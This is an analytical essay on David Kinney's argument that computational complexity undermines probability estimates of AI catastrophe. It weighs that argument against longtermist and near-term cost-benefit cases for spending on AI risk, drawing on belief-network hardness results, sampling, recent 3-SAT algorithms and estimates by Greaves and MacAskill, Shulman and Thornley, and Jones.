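# What David Kinney's complexity argument implies for giving priority to existential risk from AI

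## Kinney's argument that far-future reasoning cannot guide action

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future largely determine which of our present actions are best. Its defenders reason that far more people could live in the future than live today, so an event that closed off that future would be worse than almost anything that could happen to people now. They give special weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and many count advanced AI among the gravest. To compare spending on these risks with other uses of money, they rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so even a small probability of an enormous loss can produce a large expected loss.

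The far-future case for spending to reduce AI risk rests on the value of the many people who could live later, while the near-term case rests on the harm AI could do to people alive now. Both need a justifiable probability of AI catastrophe.

The philosopher David Kinney doubts that anyone has one. He gave his reasons in *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. His CV lists the post under "Other Writing", separately from his journal articles, and also lists a talk that November at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, "Computational Complexity and Consequentialism". Kinney was then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and now teaches at Washington University in St. Louis.

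### The argument in ordinary language

Kinney's first premise, Prevent Possible Harms, applies to any event that might occur, however far off. If the event would cause a large enough loss, people ought to make sacrifices now to reduce the event's probability or soften its effects. Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism because it can require great sacrifices to lower a tiny probability. Kinney does not object to fanaticism, and he thinks people ought to be fanatics if the principle could guide action.

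Under its companion principle, Don't Prevent Impossible Harms, spending resources to prevent an event that will not occur is unjustified, however great the harm would be. A collision between Venus and the Earth tomorrow would be a disaster, but there is no reason to spend resources preventing it because Venus will stay in its orbit.

The argument depends most on its third premise, No Efficient Algorithm. According to this premise, there might be no efficient procedure that can take any theory of how all possible events bear on one another, along with any terrible event, and correctly determine whether the event could occur on that theory. Together with the first two premises, this implies that there might be no efficient procedure for deciding whether people ought to pay to prevent such an event.

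To guide action, a principle has to tell real, limited agents what to do in the cases they face. Kinney's requirement is stricter, because people must be able to work out efficiently, for any given case and not only the ones they face, whether the principle recommends an action. Much of the dispute over his argument is about the words "any given case". He also assumes that human reasoners share the limits of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

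### Belief networks and hard problems

Kinney makes the third premise precise by representing a theory as a belief network, which is a set of propositions joined by arrows, with the probability of each proposition given those that point to it. In an example from Conitzer's lecture slides *Bayesian networks*, it rains with probability 0.3 and the sprinklers run, independently, with probability 0.4. Arrows lead from these two propositions to a third, that the grass is wet. A table gives the probability of wet grass in each of four cases: 0.1 with neither rain nor sprinklers, 0.8 with sprinklers alone, 0.7 with rain alone and 0.9 with both. The overall probability of wet grass is the sum of these four values, each multiplied by the probability of its case: 0.042 + 0.224 + 0.126 + 0.108 = 0.5.

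Adding up four cases is easy, but the number of cases doubles with each additional yes-or-no proposition, so forty propositions give more than a trillion. Some methods avoid most of the adding when a network is sparse or shaped like a tree. Kinney's argument depends on whether any method can avoid it in every network.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem belongs to the class P, and counts as tractable, if some algorithm always solves it in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in that size, such as its square or cube. A problem belongs to NP if anyone with the right hint can check a "yes" answer that quickly. Kinney's example is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to zero. For −9, −4, 3, 6 and 11, anyone given the hint "−9, 3 and 6" can confirm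 that the answer is "yes" with one sum. Without hints, nobody knows a method that is fast for all lists, and trying every selection from sixty numbers takes more than a billion billion sums.

Every problem in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, so their answers can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Most specialists believe it, but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

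### Why Cooper's theorem holds

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that inference in belief networks is NP-hard. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag credit him with the first proof. Kinney uses a very weak form of the theorem, in which even deciding whether a given proposition has a probability above zero is NP-hard.

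The proof turns a problem of logic into a problem of probability. The logical problem, satisfiability, is to decide whether the variables in a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. In 3-SAT, a version of this problem, the formula consists of clauses joined by "and", each with at most three variables joined by "or". 3-SAT is in NP and is NP-hard.

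Conitzer encodes this formula:

($x_1$ or not $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$)

Each variable becomes a node that is true with probability one half. Each "or" becomes a gate, a node whose probability table contains only zeros and ones. The gate for the first clause is true with probability 1 when $x_1$ is true or $x_2$ is false, and with probability 0 otherwise. The second clause has two "or"s, so it needs two gates. Arrows from both clauses lead to a last node, which is true exactly when both clauses are. The network has seven nodes, and only the three for the variables are random.

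The last node is true exactly when the coin tosses satisfy the formula. Of the eight equally likely outcomes, the two with $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true violate the first clause, and the one with all three true violates the second. The other five satisfy the formula, so the last node has probability 5/8. If we add two more clauses, one requiring $x_2$ to be true and the other requiring $x_1$ to be false, any outcome that satisfies both violates the first clause, so the probability falls to zero.

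The same construction works for every formula. The last node is true with probability at least $1/2^n$ if a formula with $n$ variables has a solution, and with probability zero otherwise. The translation is quick because it needs only two-input gates, and their number grows in proportion to the length of the formula. Anyone who could efficiently tell zero from more than zero in every belief network could therefore efficiently solve every case of 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP. Computing the exact probability is at least as hard, since it amounts to counting the solutions and dividing by $2^n$.

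### Attaching a catastrophe

The last node in the network could stand for a harm, such as the collapse of a power grid, which happens only if every safeguard fails. Each clause is then a safeguard, and its variables are the conditions under which it fails. The collapse has positive probability exactly when some combination of conditions defeats all the safeguards. With hundreds of conditions and safeguards that overlap in complicated ways, an engineer who wants to know whether such a combination exists must again solve a satisfiability problem.

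In the formal version of his argument, Kinney assigns each proposition a number for how much total utility would change if it were true. He then considers only propositions whose truth would lower total utility by more than a set amount, and asks whether their probability is above zero. He needs this restricted problem to be as hard as the general one, but it might be easier, because harmful propositions might always sit in parts of a network where probabilities are easy to compute.

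To close it, he adds a premise, Independence of Bad Outcomes, which says that no machine can work out which of a network's propositions are the very bad ones from its arrows and probabilities alone. He compares the task to reading a large spreadsheet that gives all the probabilities but identifies each proposition only by a number. A reader could not tell which rows describe disasters.

Taken literally, the premise is too strong. Kinney states it for any one network and any one assignment of values, but for a single fixed case a trivial machine can always print the right list. He needs only the weaker claim that no single machine succeeds for every assignment of values, which is true because the machine is not given the values as input. He could also drop the premise, because the power grid example shows that the final event in the network can be a catastrophe for any formula, and this alone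 makes the restricted problem NP-hard.

A commenter on the post objected that intelligent agents steer away from bad outcomes, so badness and probability may be connected in the real world. Kinney answered that a utility function contains information that nobody can extract from probabilities. That is mathematically correct, but it does not rule out the connection the commenter suggested, which could make real cases easier than the worst ones.

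The full result assumes that P ≠ NP, that people ought to take costly steps against any sufficiently bad event with positive probability, and that they never ought to do so against an event with probability zero. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine, for every belief network and every sufficiently harmful proposition in it, whether people ought to take those steps.

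### From "will not occur" to "has probability zero"

The second premise means different things in the two versions of the argument. In ordinary language it concerns events that will not occur, while in the formal version it concerns events with probability zero.

Many events that will not occur have a positive probability, so a house that never burns down may still have been worth insuring. If Don't Prevent Impossible Harms were about what actually happens, it would imply that insuring such a house was a mistake. One commenter at first read it that way and suggested new wording. The premise is plausible only in its formal version, which is about harms with zero probability. That version is close to a truism, because no one can lower a probability that is already zero.

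The opposite gap, which Kinney raises himself, is that events with probability zero can occur. Suppose a bus is equally likely to arrive at any instant between three and four o'clock. Each exact instant has probability zero, yet the bus arrives at one of them. If an arrival at exactly 3:30 would be terrible, it seems reasonable to pay something to block the road. Kinney replies that a longtermist who argues this way needs a decision theory that recommends sacrifices to prevent some zero-probability events but not others, while still ranking ordinary actions by expected value. He finds this project interesting but undeveloped. His reply is fair, but the puzzle matters little for the catastrophes in dispute, because people who worry about extinction have in mind a broad class of events that could happen at many times and in many ways.

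Other commenters wanted to give every catastrophe worth discussing some positive probability and argue only about how high that probability should be. One divided the possible worlds of the year 2100 into those in which AI has caused extinction and those in which it has not, and thought it absurd to give either group a probability of zero. Kinney answered with the example of an infinite series of fair coin tosses. The possible series can also be divided into two groups, those with finitely many heads and those with infinitely many, and the first group has probability zero.

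The coin example proves that dividing possibilities into two groups does not guarantee that each has a positive probability. But we can assign a probability of zero in that example because we know the mechanism completely, an endless run of independent fair tosses. Kinney insists in the same exchange that nobody understands advanced AI nearly so well, so his example gives no reason to set the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero.

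The formal argument faces a similar objection. In a finite network, a proposition can have probability zero only if some table contains a zero. If each gate in the example has a tiny chance of misfiring, no table contains a zero or a one, and every proposition has a positive probability. Deciding whether a proposition has a positive probability, which was the hard problem, becomes easy because the answer is always yes. Kinney anticipates this objection and warns that if everything is possible, Prevent Possible Harms will direct ever more resources towards ever less likely catastrophes. He adds that if one asks instead whether a probability exceeds some threshold, the problem is NP-hard again.

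Someone who cannot tell whether a probability is zero might assign it a small positive number. Kinney rejects this too, because the number may contradict the person's other beliefs. It would do so in the extended formula above, where the tables fix the probability at zero. Kinney is right about this, but he admits that he has no worked-out theory of what a limited agent ought to do instead.

### The condition that P ≠ NP

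Kinney acknowledges that his argument fails if P = NP. He concedes that part of his evidence for the conjecture that P ≠ NP is a survey of experts, which is awkward because he distrusts that kind of evidence about AI. His better evidence is that nobody has ever found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

The conjecture that P ≠ NP is also weaker than it may look. It rules out polynomial time for NP-hard problems but does not imply that they take exponential time, where each added variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. Some functions grow at rates between the two. For example, $n^{\log n}$ outgrows every polynomial, but at $n = 1{,}000$ it is about $10^{30}$ (with logarithms to base 2), while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. Kinney wrote in a comment that, unless P = NP, the time for inference "will still grow exponentially in the size of the input belief network". That claim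 needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, usually the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least about $c^n$ steps for some constant $c$ greater than 1.

AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. OpenAI published its result on October 26 with the announcement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), dated October 27, presents another algorithm, and an internal Claude model found its core with no human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. In a network of coins and gates like Conitzer's, that count divided by $2^n$ is the probability of the last node, so the algorithms can compute the exact probability as well as determine whether it is above zero.

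None of this makes inference easier in practice. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, which for a million variables divides the exponent by only about four. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold an input of that size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of the type Anthropic uses gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

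P versus NP remains open. Kwisthout and colleagues explained in 2010 that an algorithm slower than polynomial but faster than exponential would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis but not P ≠ NP, and the new algorithms are of this kind. Kinney's conditional therefore still stands. The worst cases may even be nearly as bad as his comment implied. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider it still plausible that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, which is a slightly weaker hypothesis.

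Claims that inference in belief networks is exponentially hard have lost their support. Kwisthout and colleagues assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that inference takes more than polynomial time on any class of networks that strays far enough from the shape of a tree, but the hypothesis is false, so their proof no longer supports that conclusion. How much the new algorithms speed up other problems depends on how many variables the translation into 3-SAT adds. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples from graph theory in which a natural translation needs on the order of $n \log n$ variables, enough to cancel the gain. Cooper's theorem is unaffected because it never used the hypothesis.

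Kinney concludes that there is currently little reason to take predictions of extinction from AI seriously, because he sees no explicit model, checked against data, that gives such extinction a positive probability.

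## The case from the value of the far future, and the replies to Kinney

The best-known calculation in favour of spending on AI risk for the sake of future people comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021). *The Case for Strong Longtermism* compares what 100 dollars can do for people living more than about a century from now with what it can do before then. Its benchmark for the near future is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for roughly 4,000 dollars, or 0.025 lives per 100 dollars. Greaves and MacAskill give a life the same weight whenever it occurs, and they concede that even a modest discount on later lives would defeat the argument.

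### A product of four numbers

Most effects of a present action fade or become unpredictable over the centuries. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in persistent states, their term for conditions that would last an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is one such state, and another could be rule by an artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability in virtually every domain, whether it seized power or an authoritarian leader handed power to it. If the world may soon settle into a good or a bad persistent state, an action that changes the odds of each has effects that last as long as the state does.

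Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much is at stake by multiplying the duration of civilisation by its population. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives in each century, $10^{14}$ people are still to come. Settling the solar system would raise the number to $10^{27}$, and settling the Milky Way to $10^{36}$, even without any conscious digital beings. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of lives, since even a 0.01% chance that biological humanity fills the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ to it. Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least $10^{24}$. For readers who distrust speculative scenarios, they repeat the calculation with $10^{18}$ and with $10^{14}$. The $10^{14}$ estimate assumes that there is no chance of space settlement or digital minds.

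They then assume a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, and they assume that a billion dollars of careful spending would avert 1% of that risk. A billion dollars contains $10^7$ portions of 100 dollars, so on the main population estimate each portion does as much good as saving this many lives:

$10^{24} \times 0.001 \times 0.01 \div 10^7 = 10^{12}$

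The same method gives figures for other risks. The table shows Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the value of 100 dollars, in lives saved or their equivalent.

| Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Asteroid detection | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
| $10^{18}$ | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| $10^{14}$ | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

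If there are $10^{14}$ future lives, AI is the only one of these risks for which mitigation still beats bednets, and it is also the one for which Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence. Asteroid detection, which they can quantify much better, falls short of bednets by a factor of more than 800.

Even in the bottom row, AI safety does 4,000 times as well as bednets, so the chance of catastrophe would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in four million for the two to be equal. Greaves and MacAskill give one set of inputs on which their case fails: $10^{14}$ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and a billion dollars that removes only 0.001% of that chance, which together yield 0.001 lives per 100 dollars. They consider such a combination unreasonable but acknowledge that the issue is contentious.

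Drawn as a belief network, this calculation has three nodes in a row, for whether someone spends the money, whether a catastrophe occurs and whether the future people live. Anyone can work out its probabilities by hand, without inference over a network of all possible events, so Cooper's theorem that inference is NP-hard does not affect the arithmetic. Kinney's argument can matter here only through the numbers used as inputs.

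### A few propositions in a simple network

Kinney's theorem concerns a method that works for every belief network and every terrible event. Longtermists can reply that they don't need a method this general, only answers about a few propositions in networks simple enough to use. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describe the standard case for longtermism as one about a small set of risks. Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses just two simple models that compare long-term with short-term interventions to examine the worry that the far future is too hard to predict.

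Kinney answers that the probability of an outcome does not become easy to compute because the outcome would be terrible. The known shortcuts work best in the sparse parts of a network, and he sees no reason why extinction should always be in one of them.

Kinney is right that badness does not make the calculation easier, but the reply requires only that people choose small networks. NP-hardness describes how the amount of computation grows as networks get larger without limit, and it implies nothing about any single network. A commenter on Kinney's post added that forecasters cannot be relying on intractable networks, because they would then have no probabilities to report. On this view, the only remaining question is whether the tractable networks they use predict well.

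In response, Kinney conceded that people may reason almost perfectly about some familiar systems, as a tennis player does when returning a serve. But he again objected that the probability a person states may contradict their other beliefs.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that people always reason with coarse models and overlook possibilities. They propose a catch-all category for everything that nobody has thought of, and hold that a decision can still be reasonable given the assessments people have. Kinney's problem is different, because his forecaster holds all the relevant beliefs but hasn't worked out what they imply. Standard probability theory does not allow for this, since it assumes that agents have already drawn every consequence of their beliefs.

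But doctors and insurers have not drawn every consequence of their beliefs either, so this failing alone cannot discredit forecasts about AI in particular. To single out AI forecasts, Kinney appeals to evidence. He argues that climate data limit the choice to a set of networks in which people can efficiently work out that a catastrophe has positive probability, and that there are no comparable data for choosing which networks to use for AI. That may be a good objection, but it depends little on complexity theory.

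### Thresholds

Someone deciding how to spend money rarely needs to know whether a probability is exactly zero. Suppose that no event can do harm greater than $b$, and that every preventive measure costs at least $c$. A measure that removed a danger completely would be worth at most $p \times b$, where $p$ is the probability of the harm. It can be worth its cost only if $p$ is greater than $c/b$, so any danger with a probability below $c/b$ can be ignored.

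Kinney replies with his Proposition 7, that it is still NP-hard to decide whether a probability exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 0.5. The proposition is true, but his proof fails. He starts from a theorem in Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994), that it is NP-hard to decide whether any complete assignment of "true" and "false" to the propositions in a network has a probability above a given number. Kinney reasons that if one of $n$ propositions has a probability above $\varepsilon$, that probability is a sum over the possible settings of the other $n-1$, so at least one setting must contribute more than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$. But $n-1$ true-or-false propositions have $2^{n-1}$ settings. With the correct count, he can conclude only that some assignment has a probability above $\varepsilon/2^{n-1}$. This holds in every network when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5,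 so establishing it does not solve the NP-hard problem in Shimony's theorem.

A short repair works. Take a network of coins and gates like Conitzer's, and let $q$ be the probability that the coin tosses satisfy its formula. Add one more node, which is always true if the formula is true and is otherwise true with chance $t$. Its probability is

$q + (1-q)t = t + (1-t)q$

which exceeds $t$ exactly when $q$ is above zero, and so exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone who could efficiently compare probabilities with the threshold $t$ could therefore solve every case of 3-SAT.

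The repaired proof also shows that these hard cases matter little in practice. If the formula has 100 variables and a single solution, $q$ is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. With a threshold of 0.001, the decision-maker has to distinguish a probability of exactly 0.001 from one that is higher by less than $10^{-30}$. At the threshold, the benefit of acting equals the cost of the measure, so a mistake wastes less than $10^{-27}$ of that cost. Unless P = NP, no efficient method gets every comparison right, but a method that went wrong only in cases like these would be good enough for a longtermist.

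### Sampling

Such a method exists for probabilities that do not depend on any evidence. A computer runs through the network, randomly setting each proposition to true or false according to the probabilities in its table, and records whether the catastrophe occurred. After many runs, the share that ended in catastrophe approximates the probability of catastrophe. A larger network makes each run longer but does not increase the number of runs needed for a given margin of error.

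Kinney accepts this but objects to the computing time required. The number of runs grows with $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error and $\delta$ is the chance that the estimate falls outside it, so halving the margin quadruples the time. He sets $\delta$ at 0.0001 and supposes that a margin of 0.05 takes one minute. A margin of 0.01 then takes 25 minutes, 0.001 takes about 42 hours, 0.0001 takes 174 days and 0.00001 takes 47 years. He concludes that sampling becomes impractical for improbable catastrophes, where only very small errors are acceptable.

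These figures overstate the computing time needed to tell a small risk from none. A single simulated catastrophe proves that catastrophe has a positive probability in the model. If that probability is 0.0001, about 92,000 runs have a 99.99% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. If the constant in Kinney's formula is one, his one-minute estimate uses about 3,700 runs, so 92,000 runs take 25 minutes. His 174 days is the time needed to measure any probability, including one near a half, to within 0.0001.

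An empty result is less informative, because it suggests that the probability is below 0.0001 but doesn't show whether it is zero. Nobody can know in advance how many more runs it would take to find out. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that it is NP-hard even to determine whether the required number is finite.

Kinney's estimates of computing time do apply to small changes in a middling risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a billion dollars lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.00001. Someone who thought the risk was near 50%, and who wanted to detect that change by simulating the world with and without the money, would need on the order of 47 years of computation. Using the same random draws in both simulations, and looking only for runs in which the money changes the outcome, would take far less time. If the money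 never does harm, the first such run should appear within about four hours. Greaves and MacAskill avoid the problem by directly estimating the share of the risk that the money removes.

Sampling has a more serious problem when a forecaster must take evidence into account, as when estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe given everything that people have observed so far. In the power grid example, suppose that $n$ conditions, each as likely as not, determine which safeguards fail. A coin toss connects an alarm either to the grid or to a separate row of $n$ coins. In the first case the alarm sounds if the grid collapses, and in the second it sounds if all $n$ coins land heads. If $k$ of the $2^n$ combinations of conditions defeat all the safeguards, the probability that the alarm is connected to the grid, given that it sounds, is $k/(k+1)$.

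That probability is zero if no combination defeats the safeguards and at least one half if any does. Even a crude estimate with an error below one quarter would distinguish the two cases and so solve an NP-hard problem, which means the hard cases are no longer concentrated near a threshold. Sampling fails because the computer must discard every run in which the alarm does not sound. With 100 conditions and one fatal combination, the alarm sounds in about one of every $10^{30}$ runs.

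Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that approximating a probability is in general NP-hard, even with a single piece of evidence. They also prove that the approximation becomes efficient in networks without extreme conditional probabilities, meaning ones arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that near-certain connections make it possible to encode a logic problem in a network. If every part of the alarm and the grid occasionally misfired, this encoding would no longer work. But a large amount of evidence can make the problem hard again, because a thousand noisy readings of one safeguard reveal its state almost as surely as a perfect reading.

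Excluding extreme probabilities such as zero means treating every catastrophe as possible, which again raises Kinney's worry about endless spending on ever less likely ones. In a comment, Kinney said he thought his opponents' best response was to give every event a positive probability, cap both the harms and the costs, and hope that simulations are precise enough.

How well sampling works depends on the cap on future lives. With $10^{14}$ future lives at stake, spending on AI safety is as cost-effective as spending on bednets when the chance of catastrophe is one in four million, and at Kinney's rate a simulation would need about a week to find a catastrophe that rare. With $10^{24}$ lives, the break-even chance falls to about one in $4 \times 10^{16}$, and the search would take 190 million years. Sampling can support the far-future case when the risk is substantial, as Greaves and MacAskill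 assume, but it cannot rule out the tiny risks that would still justify spending if the future is as large as they believe.

### Comparing strategies over an unlimited future

Kinney doubts that people can work out the probabilities. E. G. Blee-Goldman, a venture investor, goes further in *Everybody Wants to Rule the Future*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, arguing that even people who knew the probabilities perfectly could not determine which of two long-run interventions is better.

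The argument uses a standard model called a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step an agent chooses an action, the world moves at random to a new state, and the agent collects a reward but sees only partial evidence of the new state. An intervention, such as funding AI safety now, limits which strategies are available afterwards. Blee-Goldman ranks interventions by the highest expected total reward that any remaining strategy could achieve.

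Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, considered the closely related problem of determining whether some strategy achieves more than a given value when the agent acts over an infinite or indefinite period. They proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, solves every case of it. Blee-Goldman turns this into a comparison by adding a safe alternative with a known value. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and we want to know whether the best strategy in some problem is worth more than 50. A safe state that gives a reward of 5 at every step forever is worth exactly 50. An algorithm that could always tell whether entering the problem is better than the safe state could therefore also tell whether the problem's best strategy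 is worth more than 50, which no algorithm can do in every case.

The proof is sound, but Greaves and MacAskill point out that their argument requires only a lower bound on the far-future benefits that people can attain, so they do not need to find the best possible strategy. The value of one fixed, simple strategy provides such a bound, and in a fully specified model a computer can usually find that value by solving a set of linear equations, even over an infinite future. Many particular comparisons are also easy despite undecidability. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, whose theorems Blee-Goldman also uses, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) stress that existing algorithms are fast and nearly optimal in many cases, although nobody can guarantee this in every case.

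Another reply, from a LessWrong reader, is that many longtermists expect a short unstable period, perhaps the present one, after which the world settles into a lasting state. Greaves and MacAskill's persistent states fit this description. Choosing well would then be no harder than solving a problem with a fixed, finite number of steps. Such a problem is decidable because a computer could in principle try every strategy. It is still hard, because Lusena and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly optimal strategy unless P equals NP or the larger class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

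Blee-Goldman answered that expecting instability to last ten years is not the same as knowing that it will end after ten. The period ends when the world reaches a lasting state, good or bad, and the timing depends on what people do, so the horizon is indefinite. People also could not always recognise a good state when they reached it, because Rice's theorem rules out any general method for determining what an arbitrary program will do. But that theorem, like Cooper's, concerns methods that must work in every case, and engineers do prove that particular programs behave as intended.

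The point about the horizon is stronger, but a longtermist can answer it by assuming a limit on how long the instability is likely to last. Suppose that, whatever anyone does, the chance that the world is still unsettled halves every decade. After 170 years it is below one in 100,000, the change in risk that Greaves and MacAskill expect from a billion dollars. A planner could then ignore everything later and still correctly rank two options that differ by that much. But the limit has to hold whatever anyone does. If some strategies, such as an open-ended moratorium on AI development, could prolong the unstable period without limit, the planner can never safely ignore what comes later, and the problem is again in the class that Madani and colleagues proved undecidable.

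## The case from the risk to people alive today

People who care nothing for future generations still have reason to fear an AI that might kill them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, cited a forecast that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, and concluded that it might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. He thinks asking people to care about the year 30,000 makes it needlessly hard to persuade them of this danger. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, in the newsletter Slow Boring, likewise argues that the case for caring about existential risk doesn't need any ambitious philosophy. Other writers have since tried to work out how much it is worth paying to reduce the danger to living people.

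### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

Governments price safety by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life, and US agencies infer it mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

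In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. For the coming century they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

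They propose a set of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To be conservative, they use a low value of 7 million dollars per life, discount future benefits at 7% a year, and suppose that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end. The benefit to Americans is then

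330 million × 5/9 × 0.001 × \$7 million ÷ $1.07^{10}$ ≈ \$650 billion

About 80% of this benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, and with less severe assumptions about discounting and the value of life, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

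The weak point is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley do not derive. They ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and find it plausible that the measures would avert a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The result also supports few conclusions about AI in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most 10 billion dollars of the programme. On the same conservative assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000.

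Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should ask governments to do only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. Far-future reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would reject them. A government that followed cost-benefit analysis would already fund the most effective measures, and further measures would reduce the risk by less. Suppose that an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape lower the total risk from 1% to 0.5%, but monitoring that then halves the second chance lowers it by only another 0.25 percentage points.

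### Jones's model of optimal spending

Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At a value of 10 million dollars per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

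In Jones's model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction at the end of a decade. The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. Jones assumes these effects because he has no data on them. He gives future generations no weight and calculates that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with randomly varied inputs, the best share averages 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them it is best to spend nothing.

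These figures, from the March 2025 version of the paper, are inconsistent with the value Jones puts on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to 1.58 years of GDP, or about 134,000 dollars per person. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars per life. The inconsistency seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, which understates the cost by a factor of ten.

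In Jones's equations, correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. He notes that the best amount to spend on a 0.1% risk is zero, so zero becomes the best amount for his central case of 1%. His figure for a 0.5% risk, 8.3% of GDP a year, becomes the figure for a 5% risk. Large spending may still be right, but only for people who already think the risk is considerably higher than Jones's cautious baseline.

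Jones is also far more pessimistic than Shulman and Thornley about how much spending can lower the risk. US GDP is about $29 trillion a year, so on his assumptions the first $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least twenty times as much.

### Worth paying for, or worth putting first

The basic calculation needs only three numbers:

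benefit = people × value of a statistical life × reduction in risk

At 13 million dollars per life for 340 million Americans, spending a billion dollars breaks even if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by about 2.3 in 10 million. The 13 million is a round figure, somewhat above the 11.8 million that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021. With the 2021 value and a population of 330 million, the break-even reduction is 2.6 in 10 million.

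A programme can easily pass this test without deserving priority. If a charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars, it can save 200,000 people with a billion dollars. To save as many of the world's eight billion people in expectation, a billion dollars spent on AI would have to lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000, about 110 times the reduction needed to pass the test. A reduction of one in a million would be worth more than 4 billion dollars to Americans, but it would save only 8,000 people worldwide in expectation, 4% as many as the charity would.

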